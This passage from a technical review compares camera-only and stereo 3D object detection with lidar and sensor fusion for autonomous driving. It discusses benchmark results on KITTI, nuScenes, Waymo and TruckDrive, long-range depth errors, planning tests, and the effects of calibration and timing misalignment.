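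With PointRCNN, AP3D on moderate cars rose from 50.1 to 51.7 on the validation images and from 42.4 to 43.9 on the test set. You et al. reported 44.6 on the test set for the same starting method, and the lower 42.4 probably reflects KITTI's switch to 40 recall levels between the two results. The grid detector, a version of PIXOR that produces only bird's-eye-view boxes, gained more, with APBEV rising from 61.1 to 64.3 on the validation images.

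The gain came mostly from nearby cars. PointRCNN's AP3D on moderate cars rose from 64.1 to 66.5 within 30 m, but went from 18.1 to 18.0 between 30 and 70 m. APBEV at the longer range rose from 29.5 to 31.8. Connecting the networks appears to sharpen the outlines of cars more than it corrects their distance, and Qian and colleagues interpret their depth measurements the same way. On Argoverse, another driving dataset with stereo images, connecting the networks raised AP3D for moderate cars at an IoU of 0.7 from 11.1 to 11.3, compared with 34.6 for lidar.

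The system took 0.49 seconds per image, and the stereo network used 0.39 seconds of that.

### Large pre-trained stereo networks

PSMNet reached its best accuracy only after training on lidar recordings from KITTI's own streets. The main advance since then has been networks that work with new cameras and in new places without such retraining. *FoundationStereo* (Wen, Trepte and colleagues, 2025), from Nvidia, trained a network on a million computer-generated stereo pairs and several existing datasets. The network also uses features from the single-image network Depth Anything V2, which help where stereo matching fails.

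On KITTI's 2012 and 2015 stereo benchmarks, FoundationStereo got 2.3% and 2.8% of pixels badly wrong without having trained on either dataset (a "zero-shot" test). Networks that trained only on Scene Flow, a standard synthetic dataset, got between 3.7% and 6.5% badly wrong.

These benchmarks accept any disparity within three pixels of the truth, which is far too loose for distant cars, so a one-pixel limit is more informative. *Fast-FoundationStereo* (Wen, Dewan and Birchfield, 2025) reports that FoundationStereo's error exceeds one pixel on 8.2% of pixels in the 2012 benchmark and 18.7% in the 2015 one.

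FoundationStereo takes 0.7 seconds to process a KITTI image on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre processor, which is too slow for driving. *Fast-FoundationStereo* describes how the Nvidia team made it about ten times faster. They trained a small network to reproduce the large one's features, searched for faster replacements for each block of the matching stage, and removed redundant parts of the stage that refines the result. They also used the large network to label 1.4 million stereo pairs from internet videos for extra training data. On the same graphics card and smaller images, the time fell from 496 to 49 milliseconds, or 21 with software optimisation. The share of badly wrong pixels was 2.35% on the 2012 benchmark and 3.25% on the 2015 one, close to the original's.

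*WAFT-Stereo* (2026) reports first place on both KITTI stereo benchmarks after training on KITTI images. A version trained only on synthetic images made at least 10% fewer large errors on the 2015 benchmark than earlier zero-shot networks. *WAVE-Stereo* (2026) runs in 66 milliseconds and does not use a network pre-trained on single images.

Stereo depth errors are still large on newer driving recordings. Schwarzkopf and colleagues found that FoundationStereo's average error was 13% of the true distance within 100 m. They also tested DEFOM-Stereo, another network that builds on single-image depth. Its average error was 16% within 100 m, 19% between 100 and 200 m, and 21% beyond 200 m.

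### From better depth to better boxes

The experiments in the two Nvidia papers measure disparity, not 3D detection. Neither paper includes the obvious test, which is to replace PSMNet with FoundationStereo in the pseudo-lidar method and keep everything else the same. Better stereo depth did improve detection in the older experiments. Retraining PSMNet added 18 points to AVOD's score in 2018, and the improved network added five to PointRCNN's in 2019. With a single camera, though, Ajadalu's newer depth networks did worse in a pseudo-lidar detector than a 2020 method had.

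Many recent stereo detectors do not use a complete depth map. The detector in *DDStereo* (Mu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) finds cars in the left image with a transformer, a type of network that compares all parts of an image with one another. A separate branch compares features from the left and right images and produces a coarse map of the distances to objects' centres. The detector then reads the distance at each car's centre from this map.

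On KITTI's test set, DDStereo scored 44.0 AP3D on moderate cars, almost the same as the 43.9 that End-to-End Pseudo-LiDAR scored six years earlier. DDStereo takes 24 milliseconds per image instead of 490, though part of that difference comes from a newer graphics card. Mu and colleagues call their result the best for stereo, but in their own table an earlier detector, ESGN, scored 46.4 at 62 milliseconds. The best single-camera detector in the table scored 18.7. This fits the rough estimate in *StereoDETR* (Mu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) that the best stereo detectors are about twice as accurate as single-camera ones.

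KITTI's small training set may be limiting these methods. Mu and colleagues consider its roughly 3,700 stereo pairs too few to train a transformer well. On Argoverse, with 13,122 training samples, DDStereo scored 25.7 on moderate cars at an IoU of 0.5. StereoDistill, which learned partly by imitating a lidar detector, scored 37.6. Both use only cameras when driving, so lidar used in training can improve a stereo detector even if the car doesn't carry lidar.

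### Measuring one disparity per vehicle

Qihao Huang's *Object-Centric Stereo Ranging for Autonomous Driving* proposes estimating the distance to vehicles 200 to 300 m away without a depth map. The system detects vehicles in the left image, then looks for a single disparity for each distant one.

The software describes each pixel by comparing it with the 24 pixels around it and recording which are brighter. This pattern stays the same if the two cameras' exposures differ slightly. For each possible shift, the software counts how many of these comparisons disagree between the two images, adds up the disagreements over all the sampled points on the vehicle, and picks the shift with the lowest total. It then refines the shift to a fraction of a pixel by fitting a parabola through that total and the totals on either side. It also searches back from the right image to the left and rejects the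 match if this search does not return to nearly the same place.

Huang argues that adding up 100 to 500 points suppresses noise, since averaging *N* independent measurements reduces the error by a factor of √*N*. With the example cameras, 30 cm apart and with a focal length of 2,000 pixels, a vehicle at 200 m has a disparity of only 3 pixels, so an error of a tenth of a pixel changes its estimated distance by nearly 7 m. If 400 points had random errors of one pixel each, their average would be off by only 0.05 of a pixel, or about 3 m.

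The argument assumes that the errors are independent, but You and colleagues found that the errors on a distant car are mostly in the same direction. All the points share any calibration error, so averaging more of them would not reduce it. If one of these cameras turned sideways by 0.02°, every disparity would change by 0.7 of a pixel, and the vehicle at 200 m would appear at about 162 m or 261 m, depending on the direction.

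Huang's system therefore uses radar to correct its stereo depth while the car is driving. It calculates the disparity that each radar distance implies, compares it with the disparity that stereo measured, and counts the differences in bins a sixteenth of a pixel wide. The most common difference, smoothed over time, becomes the correction for the whole image. A similar routine matches individual vehicles with radar detections. As with the four lidar beams, a few accurate distances remove an error that many camera pixels share, but adding radar means the system is no longer camera-only.

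Stereo matching does not depend on what an object is, so it should also work on unfamiliar obstacles, and DDStereo offers some evidence that it does. It scored 78.1 AP3D on edited road images containing 58 kinds of obstacle absent from its training data, such as a rhino and a bench, although at a very loose IoU threshold of 0.25. Huang's system loses part of this advantage at long range because it matches only inside boxes that a detector has drawn.

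Huang gives no test results. The 200 to 300 m range is a design goal, and no measurement supports the paper's rating of stereo's accuracy as "high". The most comparable measurement is the 20 m mean error that Ghilotti and colleagues found between 150 and 250 m. They used shrunken images, but their cameras were five times as far apart as those in Huang's example pair.

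## Camera-only perception since pseudo-lidar, and its remaining gap to lidar

A stereo pair covers only the road ahead, but a self-driving car also has to detect what is beside and behind it. Most of the cars that recorded the large driving datasets carry five to eight cameras facing different directions. Neighbouring views overlap only at the edges, so stereo matching works on only a small part of each image, and the software estimates most distances from single images and the car's own motion. It also has to merge the views into one scene. Pseudo-lidar did that by turning every pixel into a point in space. Most newer systems still convert image data to positions in metres but no longer assign each pixel a single distance.

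### Merging several cameras into one scene

*Lift, Splat, Shoot* (2020), by Philion and Fidler, introduced a widely used way to combine camera images into a bird's-eye-view map. A network divides each image into patches and computes features for each patch, a list of numbers that describes what it shows. It also gives the patch a probability for every distance on a fixed list, for example every metre from 4 to 60 m. The software uses the camera's calibration to find where each of those distances lies in space, and puts a copy of the features there, multiplied by that distance's probability. It then adds up the copies from all cameras that fall in the same square of the map.

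Suppose a patch at the edge of a car shows both the car at 20 m and a wall at 50 m, and the network gives these distances probabilities of 70% and 30%. The map receives the patch's features at both distances, weighted 70% at 20 m and 30% at 50 m. A depth map stores only one distance per pixel, and the weighted average would put the patch at 29 m, in the empty space between the car and the wall.

Converting image positions to metres uses the same calculation as pseudo-lidar and involves no learning. Ma and colleagues call this approach feature lifting because it moves features, rather than input data, into 3D space. Feature lifting also simplifies training. Probabilities change smoothly, so training can use errors in predicted boxes to adjust them directly, whereas Qian and colleagues had to soften the detector's grid before box errors could adjust a pseudo-lidar depth map.

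BEVFormer, a detector from 2022, works in the opposite direction, from the map to the image. For each square of the map, it picks points at several heights, calculates which pixels would show them, and collects the features there. The network doesn't explicitly predict distance, but all the squares along one line of sight lead to the same pixels, so it must still infer which of them contains the car.

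Maps need more computation at long range, because doubling the range quadruples the number of squares. When Ghilotti and colleagues adapted a planning network to the motorway, they had to fit 250 by 250 m into 200 by 200 squares. Each square was 1.25 m wide, wider than a pedestrian.

Many recent detectors avoid the problem by not using a map. *CAM3DNet* (2026) describes a detector that keeps a list of just over 900 candidate objects, each with a position in metres. The detector projects points on and around each candidate into the images, collects the features there, and corrects the candidate's position over several rounds. After each frame, it stores the 256 highest-confidence candidates, and it keeps the last four sets. For the next frame, it takes the oldest stored set, moves each candidate by its estimated velocity, adjusts for the car's own movement, and uses the results as starting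 guesses.

*Foundation4D* (2026), from Nvidia, reports that giving one trained network more frames raised its mean average precision (mAP, the average precision averaged over object types) from 37.0 with two frames 0.07 seconds apart to 47.0 with 32 frames spanning two seconds. The network processes a whole clip together, so some of those frames come from after the moment it is analysing. A car on the road doesn't have these later frames, so it would get only part of the gain.

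### Boxes and occupied space

An object detector draws boxes only around the kinds of object in its training labels. The nuScenes detection benchmark has ten kinds, and a mattress on the road is not one of them. Occupancy networks divide the space around the car into small cubes and predict which are filled, so they can detect an obstacle without classifying it. Many also predict what fills each cube.

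Foundation4D's occupancy grid extends from 20 m behind the car to 100 m ahead, and is 60 m wide and 8 m high. It contains 7.2 million cubes, each 20 cm wide. The table gives the percentage IoU between predicted and true occupied space on Nvidia's own test recordings.

| Distance ahead | All filled space | Cars | People | Poles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–50 m | 35.0 | 21.8 | 8.3 | 8.3 |
| 50–100 m | 22.9 | 7.0 | 0.8 | 1.1 |

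The test is strict. If a person fills a space three cubes deep and the network puts them 40 cm too far away, only one cube in five matches and the IoU is 20%. The score also covers space hidden behind other objects, which the network has to guess. Even so, scores near 1% mean that beyond 50 m the grid hardly ever puts a pedestrian or a pole in the right cubes. The benchmark has no separate score for unfamiliar obstacles, so it doesn't show how well the grid detects them, the task for which occupancy is most useful.

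In a smaller experiment, the Nvidia team built occupancy networks using each of the two ways of making the map. Looking up features for each square gave an IoU of 27.1 over the first 100 m, and predicting distance probabilities gave 24.0.

### Lidar as a source of training data

Like the earlier stereo and single-camera networks, almost all of these systems are trained with lidar data but don't use lidar while driving. The nuScenes benchmark allows this in its camera-only category, and the camera detector in *Bridging Perspectives* (2025) is one example.

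Lidar is particularly useful for teaching distance. A lifting detector trained without lidar data learns its distance probabilities only from errors in its final boxes, and *BEVDepth* (2022) argues that this is far too little. It projects the lidar points into each camera's image during training. Each point gives the true distance for the patch it lands on, and the network learns to give that distance a high probability. Learning geometry before detection also helps. In Nvidia's comparison, camera detectors whose networks had first learned to reconstruct 3D scenes scored above 56 mAP on nuScenes, while a detector using a general-purpose image network of the same type and size scored 49.9. This agrees with the result from DD3D, the Toyota detector trained on depth before boxes.

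One lidar scan gives a distance for only a small share of pixels, so developers combine many scans. *UniLiPs* (Ghilotti, Brucker and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to do this without human labels. The method lines up the scans from a drive into one map. Points that later scans don't hit probably belong to something that moved, so the method removes them from the map and draws boxes around the moving objects separately. It also copies labels from image-recognition networks onto the points. The map supplies three to five times as many distances for each moment as a single scan. Training a stereo network further on this denser data cut its mean error by 51.5% between 80 and 150 m, and by 22.0% between 150 and 250 m.

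Lidar's range limits the 3D labels available for training camera models. The TruckDrive highway dataset, recorded from a lorry, has 2D boxes in its camera images for objects up to 1,000 m away, but its 3D boxes stop at 400 m, the limit of its lidars' range.

Tesla sells cars without lidar but has used it in development. Luminar, an American lidar maker, named Tesla as its largest lidar customer in early 2024, and people have photographed Tesla test cars with lidar on the roof. It is unclear from these facts whether Tesla trains its networks on lidar measurements or only checks the cameras against them.

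### Scores on nuScenes and Waymo's dataset

nuScenes is more forgiving of distance errors than KITTI. As *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026) explains, a predicted box counts as right if its centre is close enough to the true centre on the ground, whatever the overlap. The benchmark calculates average precision with limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 m and takes the mean. A car placed 1.5 m too far away fails KITTI's test outright, but here it passes at two of the four limits. nuScenes also ignores vehicles beyond 50 m, pedestrians and cyclists beyond 40 m, and cones and barriers beyond 30 m. Its other headline number, the nuScenes Detection Score (NDS), gives mAP half the weight and divides the rest among errors in position, size, heading, speed and attributes such as whether a car is parked.

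*CAM3DNet* and *Foundation4D* report the camera scores below. Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) measured the lidar and fused scores in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* by running published detectors on the validation scenes.

| Sensors | Detector | mAP | NDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras | CAM3DNet, 2026 (hidden test set) | 57.1 | 64.1 |
| Cameras | Foundation4D, 2026 (validation) | 60.9 | 66.5 |
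| Lidar | TransFusion-L, 2022 | 65.5 | not given |
| Lidar and cameras | BEVFusion, 2023 | 68.5 | 71.4 |
| Lidar and cameras | GAFusion, 2024 | 72.1 | 73.5 |

The best camera system in the table is less than 5 points behind a lidar detector and 11 behind a fused one. The real gap is probably larger. Foundation4D used frames from after each moment it was labelling, while CAM3DNet used only past frames. The lidar and fused detectors are also two to four years older than the camera systems.

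Waymo's dataset doesn't allow a direct comparison with lidar, because it scores camera-only detectors with a rule that tolerates errors in distance. *LET-3D-AP* (2022) introduced the rule on the grounds that ordinary average precision counts a reasonable camera detection as false when only its distance is wrong. The scoring software moves each predicted box along the line of sight towards the true object, up to a set tolerance, before measuring the overlap. CAM3DNet scores 57.6 under this rule and 41.3 under a stricter version that deducts points according to the size of the distance error.

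Those errors are still large. In Nvidia's measurements, Foundation4D's depth estimates were off by an average of 9% of the true distance on Waymo's dataset and 15% on nuScenes, which is 4.5 m and 7.5 m for an object at 50 m. Nvidia corrected the overall scale of the estimates using the car's true path before comparing them with lidar.

### The gap by distance

TruckDrive extends the comparison to motorway distances. Ghilotti and colleagues trained a camera detector, a lidar detector and a fused detector on the same recordings. Their lorry carried ten lidars, seven of them with a range of 400 m, and at least eleven 8-megapixel cameras. The scores are mean average precision (mAP).

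| Detector | Sensors | 0–50 m | 50–150 m | 150–250 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far3D | Cameras | 35.5 | 11.1 | 0.3 |
| TransFusion-L | Lidar | 30.1 | 22.3 | 22.3 |
| BEVFusion | Both | 32.3 | 22.8 | 22.7 |

Within 50 m the camera detector did best of the three, possibly because the dataset includes traffic signs, cones and lost cargo, which are easier to recognise by appearance than by shape. Between 50 and 150 m it scored half as much as the lidar detector, and beyond 150 m it found almost nothing.

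The distant objects were still visible in the images. An ordinary image detector, which only has to draw a flat box around each object, scored 63.9 on objects within 50 m and 43.2 on objects 150 to 250 m away. That is a drop of a third, compared with 99% for the 3D score, though the two scores are not on the same scale. The failure was in locating the objects in space. The better of two depth networks, using five overlapping cameras, had a mean error of 5 m within 50 m, 17 m between 50 and 150 m, and 39 m between 150 and 250 m.

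Part of Far3D's sharp drop at long range arises because the researchers had to shrink the images threefold to stay within computing limits, as they had for the stereo networks. Far3D is also an older detector. On Nvidia's recordings, Foundation4D scored 52.2 mAP on the five main object types within 64 m and 11.2 between 108 and 200 m. That is a smaller drop than Far3D's, though the object types and scoring rules differ. The long-range score is still too low to rely on at the distances where a loaded lorry has to start braking.

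### Objects that only one sensor finds

Two detectors can miss different objects, which an average score may not show. Cao and colleagues ran a camera detector, StreamPETR, and a lidar detector, TransFusion-L, on the nuScenes validation scenes and recorded which detectors found each of 187,544 labelled objects. A detection counted if its outline, seen from above, overlapped the true one with an IoU above 0.3. The figures are percentages of the objects in each row.

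| Objects | Camera only | Lidar only | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 8.6 | 22.4 | 37.8 | 31.2 |
| Cars | 5.3 | 19.6 | 52.1 | 23.0 |
| Trucks | 2.9 | 24.2 | 46.5 | 26.4 |
| Pedestrians | 13.7 | 20.8 | 28.4 | 37.1 |
| Bicycles | 14.2 | 18.5 | 21.3 | 46.0 |
| Traffic cones | 16.8 | 14.3 | 30.2 | 38.7 |
| Within 10 m | 10.4 | 13.5 | 70.9 | 5.2 |
| 10–30 m | 11.3 | 22.8 | 46.2 | 19.7 |
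| 30–50 m | 7.7 | 26.9 | 30.2 | 35.2 |
| Beyond 50 m | 3.8 | 18.8 | 19.1 | 58.3 |

Overall, the lidar detector found 60.2% of the objects and the camera detector found 46.4%. The lidar detector led by 21 points on trucks, but the camera detector was slightly ahead on cones, with 47.0% against 44.5%. The camera detector also found about one pedestrian in seven and one bicycle in seven that the lidar detector missed. Small objects return few lidar points, and at 20 m those points may not form an identifiable shape, while the camera image still shows a recognisable cone or cyclist.

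In Cao and colleagues' results, the lidar detector's lead over the camera detector grows from 3 points within 10 m to 19 points between 30 and 50 m. Distance therefore matters as well as object size, although they conclude that only size determines which sensor detects an object. The lead is also larger behind the car than in front, probably because the rear camera on the nuScenes car has a wider lens, which leaves fewer pixels for each object.

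The percentages depend on the two detectors and on the matching rule. A cone 40 cm wide fails the overlap test once its predicted position is off by 22 cm, so the detectors probably noticed some of the cones that the table lists as found by neither. A stronger camera detector finds more of what lidar misses. The share of pedestrians found by the camera alone was 6.4% with an early detector, FCOS3D, 9.5% with BEVFormer and 13.7% with StreamPETR. The nuScenes lidar has only 32 beams, and a denser one would hit small objects more often, but the same pattern appeared on the other two datasets tested. The camera-only share was 11.2% for pedestrians and 3.8% for cars on KITTI, which has a 64-beam lidar, and 14.8% and 5.1% on Waymo's dataset. The study counts missed objects but not false alarms, and it leaves out lighting and weather.

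### Whether better boxes mean better driving

Detection scores penalise errors equally even when their consequences are very different. A car that places the vehicle ahead 2 m too near brakes a little early, while one that places it 2 m too far may brake too late. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) compares eight published nuScenes detectors on the usual measures and on one designed to reflect safety. The usual measures of error penalised camera detectors much more heavily than the safety measure did, so part of lidar's lead comes from precision that may matter little for avoiding collisions. However, PGD, a camera detector, and BEVFusion, which uses both sensors, did well on the usual measures and worse on the safety one.

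Driving performance also depends on how the planner receives information from the cameras. *TerraTransfer++* (2026) reports simulated drives through 88 nuScenes scenarios rebuilt from real recordings, scored from 0 to 1. A planner given the true positions of roads and vehicles scored 0.645. The same planner scored 0.361 when a camera network estimated boxes and lanes from the images and passed them on, and 0.574 when a camera network trained on the same data produced the planner's internal features directly. The planner had learned on perfect positions and coped badly with slightly wrong ones, so changing how it received camera information raised the score by 0.213, leaving a gap of 0.071 to the score with true positions.

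### Planning tests with and without lidar

NAVSIM is the most common test of whole driving systems, from sensors to planned path. Each system receives recordings of real driving and plans the next four seconds. NAVSIM then simulates the planned path and scores it from 0 to 100, combining collisions, leaving the road, near misses, comfort and progress.

*MOJITO* (2026) tests one planner with different sensor inputs. The planner scored 86.8 with cameras alone and 88.9 with lidar added. The collision part of the score rose from 98.0 to 98.6, and the part for staying on the road rose from 95.3 to 96.9. But when the lidar points were grouped by a method designed for scans of single objects, the score was 86.1, lower than with cameras alone. The planner saw only three camera views, shrunk and joined into one image of 1024 by 256 pixels, so lidar may have made up for detail lost from the images.

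In the comparison that *TerraTransfer++* gives, however, its own camera-only planner scores 95.5, and the best planner using cameras and lidar scores 93.5. *Driving on Registers* (2026) had already described a simple camera-only planner that could compete with planners using a second sensor. These rankings don't show that lidar is useless, because the planners differ in much more than their sensors. The *TerraTransfer++* planner learned by driving against copies of itself in simulation, while the best camera-and-lidar planner learned by imitating human drivers.

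NAVSIM also leaves little room to measure the benefit of better perception. A planner given the true position of everything in the scene scored 95.9, only 0.4 points above the best camera planner. The human drivers who made the recordings scored 94.8. *Bench2Drive-Plan* (2026) found a larger but still moderate advantage for true positions, 87.9 against 84.0 for the strongest sensor-based planner it compared. A network in MOJITO's comparison that received only the car's own state, such as its speed, scored 65.6. If knowing every true position adds so little, lidar, which supplies only part of that information, can't raise scores much either.

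One driving test showed a much larger effect from removing lidar. *AppleVLM* (2026) reports a driving score of 59.2 with both sensors, 33.6 without lidar and 29.8 without camera images. But removing the language input also lowered the score to 31.9, so the system seems to depend heavily on every input it was designed around. The result is therefore weak evidence about lidar in particular.

These tests leave out many of the situations in which a second sensor is meant to help. In NAVSIM, the other road users follow their recorded paths and don't react to the car. *RAD-LAD* (2026) warns that tests which only compare a planned path with a recording do not reliably predict how a system drives when its actions change what happens next. NAVSIM does simulate the planned path, but only for four seconds. A car at 50 km/h covers 56 m in that time, so the test depends little on detection beyond 150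 m, where the camera detector on TruckDrive found almost nothing. The recordings also come from the same collection that *TerraTransfer++* used for training, and it acknowledges that this material rarely includes severe weather or unusual times of day.

The harder tests can't compare cameras with lidar because they lack some or all of the lidar data. The second version of NAVSIM adds a stage in which the car has strayed from the recorded path. Its developers generate new camera images for this stage, as *RAP* (2025) describes, but no matching lidar data, so MOJITO's developers had to switch off their lidar input to take part. Waymo's end-to-end driving challenge focuses on rare situations. *WOD-E2E* (2025) describes its 4,021 recordings, about 12 hours in all, of events that make up less than 0.03% of daily driving. Software plans the next five seconds of driving, and the score reflects which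 paths human raters preferred. The dataset contains images from eight cameras but no lidar data.

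## Combining lidar with cameras, and what goes wrong

In a test by Cao and colleagues on the nuScenes dataset, a lidar detector found 60.2% of the labelled objects, and a camera detector found a further 8.6% that lidar had missed. A car with both sensors could therefore find more objects than a car with either one, if its software combined their data well. Combining the data is called sensor fusion, and it goes wrong when the sensors' positions or clocks are slightly off, or when one sensor stops working. Elon Musk argues that adding lidar or radar to cameras makes a car less safe, because the sensors will sometimes disagree.

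### Three ways to combine the data

Software can attach image information to lidar points. In PointPainting, an image network labels every pixel as car, road, pedestrian and so on. The software uses calibration to find the pixel that each lidar point lands on, copies the label to the point, and runs a lidar detector on the labelled points. This discards image information wherever there is no lidar point. With a 32-beam lidar, fewer than 5% of camera features match a lidar point, according to *BEVFusion* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2022).

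Software can also run a camera detector and a lidar detector separately and merge the boxes they produce. Engineers can then test each detector alone, and one can keep working if the other fails. But as Yang, Tu and colleagues (2026) point out in *FOMO-3D*, the merging usually needs elaborate hand-written rules. One published rule deletes every lidar detection that has no camera detection near it. Another adjusts the lidar detector's confidence in a detection according to whether it matches a box in the image. Both rules start from the lidar detector's list, so neither can recover an object that the lidar detector missed.

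Many current systems merge the data between these two stages. They convert both sensors' features to the same bird's-eye-view map, and one network predicts the boxes from that map.

On the nuScenes validation scenes, lidar alone scored 65.5 mAP, PointPainting 65.8, a merger of finished detections tested by Cao and colleagues 66.7, and Liu's shared-map system 68.5. The gaps are small, and the underlying detectors differ. The shared map has a much clearer advantage at marking out the road surface, including crossings, pavements and lane dividers. Liu and colleagues measured a mean IoU of 48.6 with lidar alone, 49.1 with PointPainting, 56.6 with cameras alone and 62.7 with the shared map. Most of a painted line falls between lidar points, so PointPainting discards most of what the cameras record about it.

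### One car in a shared map

Two research groups published systems named BEVFusion in May 2022. In the one by Liu and colleagues, a car 30 m ahead goes through five steps:

1. The software shrinks each of the six camera images to 704 by 256 pixels. An image network divides each one into 88 by 32 patches and computes features for every patch. The car is four or five patches wide.
2. The software spreads each patch's features over 118 distances, half a metre apart, by the method of *Lift, Splat, Shoot*. That makes about two million weighted copies, which it adds up in map squares about 0.4 m wide. Because the network is unsure of the distance, the car's image features form a streak along the line of sight.
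3. A single lidar scan puts about two rows of points on the back of the car. Another network sorts the points into cells 7.5 cm wide, computes features and flattens them onto a map. These features are in almost exactly the right place but contain little information about what the object is.
4. The software stacks the two maps, so that each square holds features from both sensors, and convolutions combine each square with its neighbours. Where the camera's streak crosses the lidar points, the network has evidence both that there is a car and of its exact position.
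5. The last layers mark the squares most likely to contain the centre of a car and predict its size, heading and speed.

The whole process takes 119 milliseconds. Adding up the copies originally took more than 500 milliseconds, and Liu and colleagues cut this to 12, partly by working out in advance which square each copy lands in. These precomputed positions are valid only as long as the cameras' calibration does not change.

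### How much each sensor adds

TransFusion, another detector, has a lidar-only version, which makes the cameras' contribution easy to isolate. Sadeghian, Hooshyaripour and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability-Driven LiDAR-Camera Fusion for Robust 3D Object Detection*, list its average precision for each type of object on the nuScenes test set.

| Object | Lidar alone | Lidar and cameras | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
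| Cars | 86.2 | 87.1 | 0.9 |
| Pedestrians | 86.1 | 88.4 | 2.3 |
| Trucks | 56.7 | 60.0 | 3.3 |
| Traffic cones | 82.0 | 86.7 | 4.7 |
| Motorcycles | 68.3 | 73.6 | 5.3 |
| Bicycles | 44.2 | 52.9 | 8.7 |
| All ten types (mAP) | 65.5 | 68.9 | 3.4 |

Adding cameras to lidar helps most with bicycles and little with cars, which lidar already detects well. Adding lidar to cameras helps much more. BEVFormer, a camera detector, scored 48.1 in the same comparison, 20.8 points below TransFusion, which came out the same year. The newer camera detector that Cao and colleagues used scored 55.0 on the validation scenes, 13.5 points below Liu's BEVFusion.

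Adding camera data to lidar can also make detection less accurate. Mo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LiDAR Point Features with Foundation Model Priors for 3D Object Detection*, attached a distance estimated from the camera image to every lidar point in KITTI. Average precision rose by 3.33 points for pedestrians and 1.12 for cyclists but fell by 1.05 for cars. They suggest that the estimated distances may not match the lidar's on large or reflective surfaces. Another test in the same paper showed a gain of 0.29 for cars, so the loss may be mostly noise. Either way, a rough distance estimate adds little when lidar has already measured the object to within a few centimetres.

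### Few points, many pixels

One scan of the nuScenes lidar returns about seven points from a pedestrian 30 m away, who covers roughly 1,500 pixels in the full-size front image. Software that combines the two has to spread those few exact distances over many pixels, as the Cornell group did when it used four lidar beams to correct stereo depth.

Yang and colleagues use a version of pseudo-lidar for this. Their system, FOMO-3D, finds objects in the image with a network trained on billions of internet pictures and estimates their distances with a single-image depth network. It turns the pixels inside each detection into points and adds them to the lidar map, then searches that map along the object's line of sight to correct the distance. These camera detections do not depend on lidar having found the object first.

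Some lidars can also aim their pulses. Gong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, describe a scanner that aims most of its pulses at objects the software is already tracking and reserves 30% for objects that only the camera has detected. They simulated this on nuScenes by discarding lidar points. With a tenth of the normal scan, the reserve raised the share of objects found on their first appearance by 5.2 percentage points. If the camera fails, the scanner goes back to following tracked objects and scanning the rest at random.

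### Calibration errors

If a camera has turned by 0.5° since its last calibration, fusion software matches a lidar point 50 m away with a spot 0.44 m to one side. With KITTI's focal length, the error is 6.3 pixels at any distance. A pedestrian half a metre wide is about 7 pixels wide in the image at 50 m, so under the PointPainting method nearly all the lidar points on the pedestrian would get the label of whatever is beside or behind the pedestrian. A car seen from behind at the same distance is 26 pixels wide, so about three quarters of its points would still get the right label.

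A shared map is less affected, because 0.44 m is only about one square and convolutions already combine neighbouring squares. *MambaFusion* (2026) tested this by rotating the cameras' assumed directions and leaving the lidar alone. It lists heat, vibration and stress on the mounts as causes of such errors and treats 0.5° as a realistic amount in cars on the road. At 0.5°, a detector with an extra component that learns to line up the two sensors kept 98.1% of its original score, compared with 96.7% without the component. The component raised the score by 1.6 NDS points with perfect calibration and by 6.5 points at 2°.

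These losses are small partly because the test kept the lidar, which supplies most of the position, correctly aligned. The nuScenes scoring rules are also lenient about position and leave out distant objects. If the lidar turned by 0.5°, every box would move. A stopped car 150 m ahead would appear 1.3 m to one side, which could put it partly in the wrong lane. Still, fusion tolerates far larger misalignments than stereo matching, which a twist of 0.02° already disrupts.

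Network design can reduce the effect of misalignment. TransFusion first predicts boxes from the lidar data, then learns which parts of the image to use for each box instead of relying on one calculated pixel. *Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion* (2025) says this looser matching makes the detector resilient to misalignment.

Online calibration corrects the error while the car is driving. For instance, the jump in distance at the side of a van should line up with an edge in the image, and software can adjust the assumed angles until such edges match. *FlowCalib* (2026) detects lidar misalignment using scene flow, the movement of points from one scan to the next. When a car drives straight ahead, stationary objects should appear to move straight backwards. If the lidar has turned by 0.5°, they also appear to drift sideways, by about 26 cm a second at 30 m/s.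 The survey *All You Need for Object Detection* (2025) rates calibration as more complex for cameras and lidar than for radar, and recommends testing fusion systems with realistic calibration and timing errors.

### Timing errors

Cameras typically record 30 to 60 images a second and lidars 10 to 20 scans, according to Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues (2025) in *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving*. Software commonly pairs each image with the scan closest to it in time. At ten scans a second, with no further coordination, that scan can be 50 milliseconds away, and a car travelling at 30 m/s moves 1.5 m in that time.

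The effect depends on the other car's direction of movement. If it is crossing the road 50 m ahead, 1.5 m is 22 pixels in a KITTI image, so the lidar points land almost a car's width from where they should. If it is driving away, the points still land on it, but the measured distance is 1.5 m out of date. Software knows how its own car is moving and can correct for that, but it has to estimate the speed of other road users before it can correct for their movement.

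Hardware can remove most of the timing gap between the camera and the lidar. The robotaxi company Zoox triggers each camera as the lidar beam sweeps past its field of view. Data can still arrive late because processing and transmission take time. In a 30-minute recording from a busy area, Zoox found moments when either the camera or the lidar data was one frame old.

Fan, Zuo and colleagues (2025) measured the effect in *Robust sensor fusion against on-vehicle sensor staleness* by running Zoox's detector, which uses lidar, radar and cameras, on camera images that were 100 milliseconds late. The table gives recall in per cent.

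| Camera input | Pedestrians | Cars | Cyclists and motorcyclists |
|---|---|---|---|
| On time | 37.6 | 74.5 | 54.0 |
| 100 ms late | 5.7 | 45.6 | 22.9 |
| Ignored | 37.5 | 69.6 | 48.1 |
| 100 ms late, after training with late data | 34.4 | 73.7 | 51.3 |

The detector performed far worse with late camera images than with none. It had learned from data in which images and lidar points lined up, and when they didn't, it missed most of the pedestrians it could find without the camera. Its precision for pedestrians also fell, from 22.6% to 7.1%.

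Fan and colleagues fixed most of this by mixing about one late example into the training data for every 80 normal ones, and performance barely changed on data that arrived on time. Both versions of the detector also received the time difference between each lidar or radar point and the image. When the researchers raised the share of late data to about one example in five, performance fell on both late and on-time data. They recommend using late data up to a delay of about 150 milliseconds and ignoring the sensor when the delay is longer.

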